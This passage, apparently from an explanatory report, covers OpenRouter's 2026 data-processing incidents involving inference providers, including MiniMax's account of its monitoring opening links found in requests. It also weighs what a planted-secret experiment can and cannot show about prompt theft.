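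OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and is adapting Moore's method for continuous checks. The Chinese company MiniMax responded on November 24. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news digest from the community site anoni.net, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention requests, and opened some of the links automatically. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It said it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

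Opening a planted link is weaker evidence than using a planted key, since an automatic scanner can open a link without anyone reading the prompt. The chat message and the login attempts show that people did read some of the prompts. The experiment doesn't show how common theft is across the market, because the team chose which services to test and could detect only thieves who acted on the planted secrets. Customers can plant their own secrets in the same way, but an unused key proves little, because someone could keep a copy of the prompt without ever using the key.
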